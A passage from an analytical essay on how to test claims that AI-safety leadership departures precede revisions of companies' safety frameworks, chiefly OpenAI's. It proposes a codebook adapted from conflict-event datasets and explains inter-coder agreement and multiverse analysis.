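A third claimed sequence concerns OpenAI's preparedness team. The Next Web pointed out that the team had reportedly gone in July 2026, whereas the company's restraint came in August. Both claims are less certain than they look.

OpenAI's restraint came in several steps. According to its account of 18 August, immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July it first paused some uses of its most advanced models in its research computing clusters, namely runs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI gave no start date for this second pause, but if it was over by 18 August, as the company's wording implies, it had begun by 4 August.

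The finding about Astra came after that. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical capabilities. In a later statement, it dated the finding to 7 August. The two-week pause probably started before either date, although early test results may have contributed to it. Fortune reported that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident either.

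The Financial Times reported that the preparedness team ended weeks after that incident. OpenAI's first act of restraint therefore came before the team's reported end, and the two-week pause may have too. Only the slowdown of Astra clearly came afterwards.

The order also depends on the kind of date used. By date of first report, the slowdown came before the team's end. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) made the slowdown public on 7 August, and Dent's article on the team's end appeared on 17 August.

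| Choice | Leadership change | Later event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times' account, by when things happened | Team ends, late July | Astra slowdown, 7 August | Team's end first |
| Financial Times' account, by first report | Team's end, mid-August | Astra slowdown, 7 August | Slowdown first |
| Any pause counts as restraint | Team ends, late July | Some model runs paused, July | Restraint first |
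| OpenAI's account | No dissolution | Astra slowdown, 7 August | Nothing to put in order, apart from one reassignment |
| Only a published revision counts | Team ends, late July | None by 1 September | No second event |

If OpenAI's denial is right, the sequence loses its first event, the removal of a team. That leaves Dylan Scandinaro's reassignment, which both sides accept, but one manager's move to a related subject is much less striking.

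The last row most weakens the case as an example of the sequence claim. When OpenAI slowed Astra, it was applying a rule it had published in April 2025, not revising its framework.

Counting only changes to the framework's text is preferable to counting every published change to safety requirements, because AI companies announce new safeguards so often that almost every entry in the broader record would follow some departure. The narrower definition does leave out some changes that may be important. On 18 August, OpenAI described strict new monitoring requirements in a blog post. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and the requirements may well matter more than anything in versions 3.1 to 3.4 of Anthropic's framework. Under the broader definition, they would count as a revision 25 days after the planned last day of Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's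 head of safety systems.

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity, but the post still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI chooses when to publish the next version, and that date affects which departures appear to come shortly before it, whether or not the company intends this. With a 90-day window, a version published by 22 October 2026 would have followed Heidecke's exit. If it had been published in mid-November, the exits of Heidecke and Scandinaro would have fallen outside the window, but that of David Robinson, who led the drafting of version 2, would have fallen inside it.

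## Writing rules that others can check

The count of safety leadership changes before the same revision of OpenAI's framework ranges from zero to ten, depending on the rules used. Writing the rules down lets someone else apply them to the same sources, check whether they get the same list, and find which rule caused any difference, although different sets of rules will still give different counts.

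### Existing lists

It is unclear whether anyone has published a dataset of AI safety leadership changes with a written codebook. The outlets that count departures do not seem to use one. The Next Web, for example, relied on Business Insider's count when it reported that twelve executives had left OpenAI in 2026 by mid-August.

Fortune's 2024 estimate that OpenAI's safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16 came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there. The article names ten people who had left, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The fall implies at least 14 exits, and more if OpenAI hired anyone in the meantime, so a reader can't work out who the others were.

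The OECD monitor sorts events into fixed fields, but those fields describe harm. Its entry on OpenAI's preparedness team lists "Business" as the affected stakeholder and the types of harm as reputational and economic. It does not name the person who led the team or record where that person went. The database of Gentry and colleagues has the right kind of fields, but it covers chief executives rather than safety leaders.

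Researchers who record wars and protests have the most useful rules to borrow. Two of their projects, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden and Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), publish detailed codebooks and have to work from often vague news reports.

### The inclusion rule and the fields

A workable inclusion rule for leadership changes has three conditions, all of which a change must meet:

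1. It happened at a company that had already published a safety framework.
2. A person stopped leading a team, or holding an office, whose main subject is severe risks from the company's models, whether or not that person left the company. Alternatively, a team with that subject lost both its own leader and its own mandate.
3. At least one dated, published source reports the change, even if the company disputes it.

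An interim appointment or a promotion that only fills a vacancy goes in the same row as the vacancy. The rule depends on the subject of the person's work, so David Robinson's exit from OpenAI counts and Joshua Achiam's does not. Andrea Vallone's case is borderline because her team worked partly on users in distress.

Borderline cases should stay in the file with a flag. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) describes how UCDP came to do this. UCDP counts a conflict as active in any year with at least 25 deaths. Early versions of the dataset left out events from years below that threshold, so a conflict in Uganda appeared only in 1997. Later versions also include its events from 1996 and 1998, and mark which years met the threshold. Users who want only the active years can filter for them.

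Each row then needs these fields:

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Row number and event number | A permanent number for the row, and one shared by all rows in the same bundle |
| Person or team | Name and company |
| Role before and role after | For a team, its task before and who does that work now |
| Kind of change | Exit, reassignment or dissolution, with who started it as a separate entry |
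| Role in the framework | Office, drafter, none known or unknown |
| Dates | Notice to staff, role-end date, last day, disclosure and first report, each with its earliest and latest possible day |
| Source for each date | The publication, and where it got the information |
| Company's account | What the company said, and when |
| Status | Established, disputed or possible |
| Linked events | The other row, and the reason for the link |
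| Recorded date | When the compiler entered or changed the row |
| Notes | A short narrative |

The source field has two parts because articles often share an origin. UCDP has a similar field for the original informant, such as "police" or "eyewitnesses". It also counts the sources its coders consulted, but such a count could mislead here because articles with the same origin would be counted separately.

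### How conflict researchers code vague dates

UCDP gives every event an earliest and a latest possible date, and a code from 1 to 5 for how precise the date is. Högbladh defines common phrases so that coders date them consistently. "Late March" runs from 15 March to the end of the month. "Recent weeks" means the three weeks before the report, and "recently" means the three days before it.

ACLED has only three codes for date precision and gives each event a single date. If a source gives only the week of an event, the coder enters the middle of that week. If it gives only the month, the coder enters the middle of the month, or the first or last day if the source mentions the beginning or end. ACLED leaves out events whose dates are vaguer than a month.

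| Precision | UCDP | ACLED |
|---|---|---|
| Exact day | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 6 days | 2 | 2 |
| A week | 3 | 2 |
| A month | 4 | 3 |
| More than a month, up to a year | 5 | Left out |

Recording an approximate date as a single day can imply an order of events that the evidence doesn't support, although single dates are convenient for maps and weekly charts. The Financial Times placed the end of OpenAI's preparedness team at the end of July 2026. ACLED's rule would record this as 31 July, and UCDP's as 15 to 31 July. If OpenAI had published a new framework on 28 July, ACLED's rule would date the team's end three days after the framework, while UCDP's would correctly leave the order undetermined.

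A compiler who followed ACLED in leaving out the events with the vaguest dates would also do more damage here than in a dataset of battles. Role changes that companies barely announce tend to have the vaguest dates, so many of them would be missing.

UCDP's scale is therefore the better one to adapt, with a sixth code for ranges longer than a year or with one end missing:

| Code | Width of the range | Example |
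|---|---|---|
| 1 | One day | Leike's role ends, 16 May 2024 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 days | OpenAI dismisses Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 28 September to 1 October 2026 |
| 3 | 7 days | Candela's role ends, 21 to 27 March 2025 |
| 4 | 8 to 31 days | Preparedness team reportedly ends, 15 to 31 July 2026 |
| 5 | More than 31 days, up to a year | Sutskever's role ends, late November 2023 to 14 May 2024 |
| 6 | More than a year, or one end unknown | Agarwal stops chairing the Safety Advisory Group, after April 2025 |

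UCDP's list of phrases needs more adjustment than its codes. Three days is a sensible reading of "recently" for a battle, because reporters often hear of one within days. But Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's move took three weeks to become public, and others have taken longer. A better initial range runs from the last day on which a source shows the old arrangement in place to the first day on which a source shows the new one. The compiler can then use the phrases to narrow that range if they come from someone who knew when the change happened.

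The codes measure how precise a date is, not whether it is correct. Dataconomy's unsupported claim that Mission Alignment ended on a specific Wednesday would get a 1, while Platformer's better but vaguer evidence would get only a 4.

Relative dates also need a clear reference point. In its article's summary, Calcalist put the preparedness move "weeks after" OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but in the text it put the decision "just days after". The first phrase may refer to the news report in August and the second to the decision in July. A compiler who can't confirm this should not use either phrase to narrow the date range.

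### A record of the preparedness dispute

The row for the team might look like this. The reassignment of the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, would have its own row with the same event number.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Team | Preparedness, OpenAI |
| Role before | Assessed catastrophic risks from models and designed ways to contain them |
| Role after | Work divided by subject among research leaders who report to Saachi Jain |
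| Kind of change | Reported as a dissolution; a vacancy if OpenAI's account is right |
| Who started it | The company |
| Role in the framework | The head of the team may propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework |
| Notice to staff | Unknown |
| Team's end | 15 to 31 July 2026, code 4. Source: Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, relayed by The Next Web |
| Disclosure date | None for a dissolution. OpenAI described the reporting lines on 18 August 2026, code 1 |
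| First-report date | No later than 16 August 2026, code 6 until someone checks the newspaper |
| Company's account | In coverage of the first report: "deeper integration" of safety and model development. On 18 August: the team has not been disbanded |
| Status | Disputed |
| Linked events | Scandinaro's reassignment (same event). Johannes Heidecke's exit (separate event, same reporting line) |
| Notes | The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Both sides accept that the work is divided by subject |

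OpenAI's account has two entries because the company first defended a restructuring and later denied having disbanded the team. A compiler who kept only the denial would lose the evidence of a reorganisation.

Listing an event as linked to a change can imply that it caused the change. Heidecke's exit belongs in the row because it changed who ran the department above the team. The Hugging Face attack should not appear as a linked event because no public evidence shows that it led to the reorganisation, even though many articles mention it alongside the team's end.

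### Two coders and Cohen's kappa

In double coding, two people apply the codebook to the same candidates without consulting each other. Suppose they judge 20 possible leadership changes:

| | Coder B includes | Coder B excludes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A includes | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Coder A excludes | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 20 |

They agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. That sounds good, but two people who both include most candidates will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

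κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Coder A includes 75% of the candidates and coder B 65%. If each chose at random at those rates, they would both include a candidate 0.75 × 0.65 = 48.75% of the time, and both exclude it 0.25 × 0.35 = 8.75% of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, 57.5%. So

κ = (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) = 0.225 / 0.425 ≈ 0.53.

The coders achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. By a common rule of thumb, this is "moderate" agreement. For comparison, the 87% agreement in the database of chief executives is a kappa of about 0.80, using the earlier estimate of 35% for chance agreement.

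The 80% agreement came mostly from easy cases. Twelve of the candidates were presumably like Heidecke, whom almost anybody would include. The coders agreed on only four of the eight that at least one of them wanted to leave out. Those eight cases determine whether a sequence appears, because a revision that comes just after an obvious departure will form a sequence under nearly any rule.

Coder A included three candidates that B rejected, and B included only one that A rejected. If A's three were all heads of small teams, the codebook probably does not say clearly enough how small a team can be. The coders should agree on new wording and publish their original answers. They should then test the new wording on candidates they have not yet discussed, because otherwise the second kappa will mostly measure how well they remember their discussion.

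Kappa can be low despite high agreement if the coders exclude very few candidates. Suppose both coders included 16 of the 20 candidates, and of the other four, one coder included three and the other included one. They would still agree on 80%, but kappa would be about −0.08. Kappa is also unstable with so few events. In the original example, it would have risen to about 0.63 if B had accepted one of the three candidates that only A had accepted. The full table should therefore be published along with kappa.

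Agreement between coders also doesn't make them right. Two people who both trusted the Wednesday date given by Dataconomy would agree perfectly on a date for which there was no evidence. UCDP puts much of its effort into other checks. Its coders are long-term employees who meet at least weekly to resolve inconsistencies, and it runs more than 50 automatic tests on the data, though only a human may change an entry. A small project can't match that, but it can easily have a computer check that no role ended before it began.

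### Why the rules should come before the framework dates

A compiler who knows when a company revised its framework can unintentionally choose a time window that gives the result they expect. Candela stopped leading preparedness about 22 days before OpenAI's 2025 revision, and Steven Adler left about 150 days before it. A 30-day window would include only Candela's change, while a 180-day window would include both, and either choice would be defensible by itself.

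The search for events needs fixed rules too. UCDP searches the news for a fixed list of words, including "kill", "wounded" and "massacre", then looks harder at conflicts that fall just short of its death threshold. This extra search is reasonable if the aim is a complete list of conflicts, but a compiler testing the sequence claim should choose the search terms in advance and apply them equally to every month.

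Framework dates are public, so nobody who follows AI companies can forget them. To reduce this problem, one person can compile the revisions while others, ideally people who do not follow the industry, code the leadership changes. The compiler can also write the rules using OpenAI's cases and then apply them unchanged to another company. The best test is to publish a dated codebook now and do the count when the next frameworks appear, so that the rules are tested on revisions that have not happened yet.

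The rules will still need correcting. UCDP numbers each version of its dataset and asks users to cite the number, and a compiler of leadership changes could do the same. Readers could then at least see when the compiler changed a rule after seeing the result.

### Running every defensible rule

Fixing the rules in advance prevents a compiler from picking the convenient one, but it doesn't show whether another reasonable rule would have given a different answer. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposes a way to find out: analyze the data under every reasonable set of choices and report all the results. The paper applied this method to a study that linked women's religious and political views to the menstrual cycle. The results depended heavily on how the raw data were processed, including who counted as single.

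For leadership changes, the choices might be these:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of change | Exits; exits and reassignments; both plus dissolutions | 3 |
| Bundling | Count rows; count events | 2 |
| Disputed and borderline rows | Include; leave out | 2 |
| Window | 30, 90 or 180 days | 3 |
| Framework revisions | Any change of substance; thresholds or safeguards only; full rewrites only | 3 |

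That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 108 versions, which a spreadsheet can handle. The count leaves out the choice between role-end date and disclosure date because those dates are used to answer different questions, and each question should have its own 108 results.

The report should give the full range of results across all 108 versions and identify which choices change them. A finding that holds in 100 versions is more robust than one that holds only when the window is 180 days and dissolutions count. If a departure precedes a revision in 70 of the 108 versions, the sequence claim is not therefore about 65% likely, because the versions share most of their data and adding windows of 170 and 190 days would change the percentage without adding evidence. The report should also show, beside each result, the number expected by chance under the same rule.

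Someone can abuse this method by adding dozens of poor rules under which a real pattern disappears or a weak one looks stronger. The only protection is to write down a reason for each rule and leave out those without a good reason.

### Whether rules flatten the events

A more basic objection is that none of this captures what a departure meant. A row for Sutskever records an exit in May 2024 with an uncertain role-end date. His part in firing the chief executive six months earlier appears only in the notes, though it may matter more than everything else in the row. Conflict researchers worry about this too. ACLED (2019) described grouping violent events into larger categories such as "civil war" or "religious" conflict as often "a reductive choice", and left that grouping to users. The codebook for Ultimate Consequences, a dataset of deadly social conflicts, gives instructions for titling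 each event but acknowledges that there is rarely a single right answer.

The objection is right about the loss, but it is less convincing as an argument for relying on narrative instead. A narrative depends on the same choices without listing them. The Next Web, for instance, had to choose whose account of the preparedness team to accept and which of OpenAI's pauses to count before it could put the end of the team before OpenAI's restraint. Both choices were reasonable at the time, but only a reader who knew the subject well would have noticed them.

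Högbladh writes that the UCDP dataset is meant for comparing conflicts, not for giving the most complete picture of any one of them. The program also records what the warring parties say they are fighting over, without making claims about their actual motives. A record of safety leaders can treat reasons for leaving the same way, by attributing Leike's stated reason to him and OpenAI's to the company.

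When one company has only a dozen or so cases, readers may well learn more from a good history of each than from any count. Someone who wants to know why Sutskever left should read about Altman's firing. But a claim that departures tend to come before revisions compares many cases, so they must all be chosen and dated in the same way.
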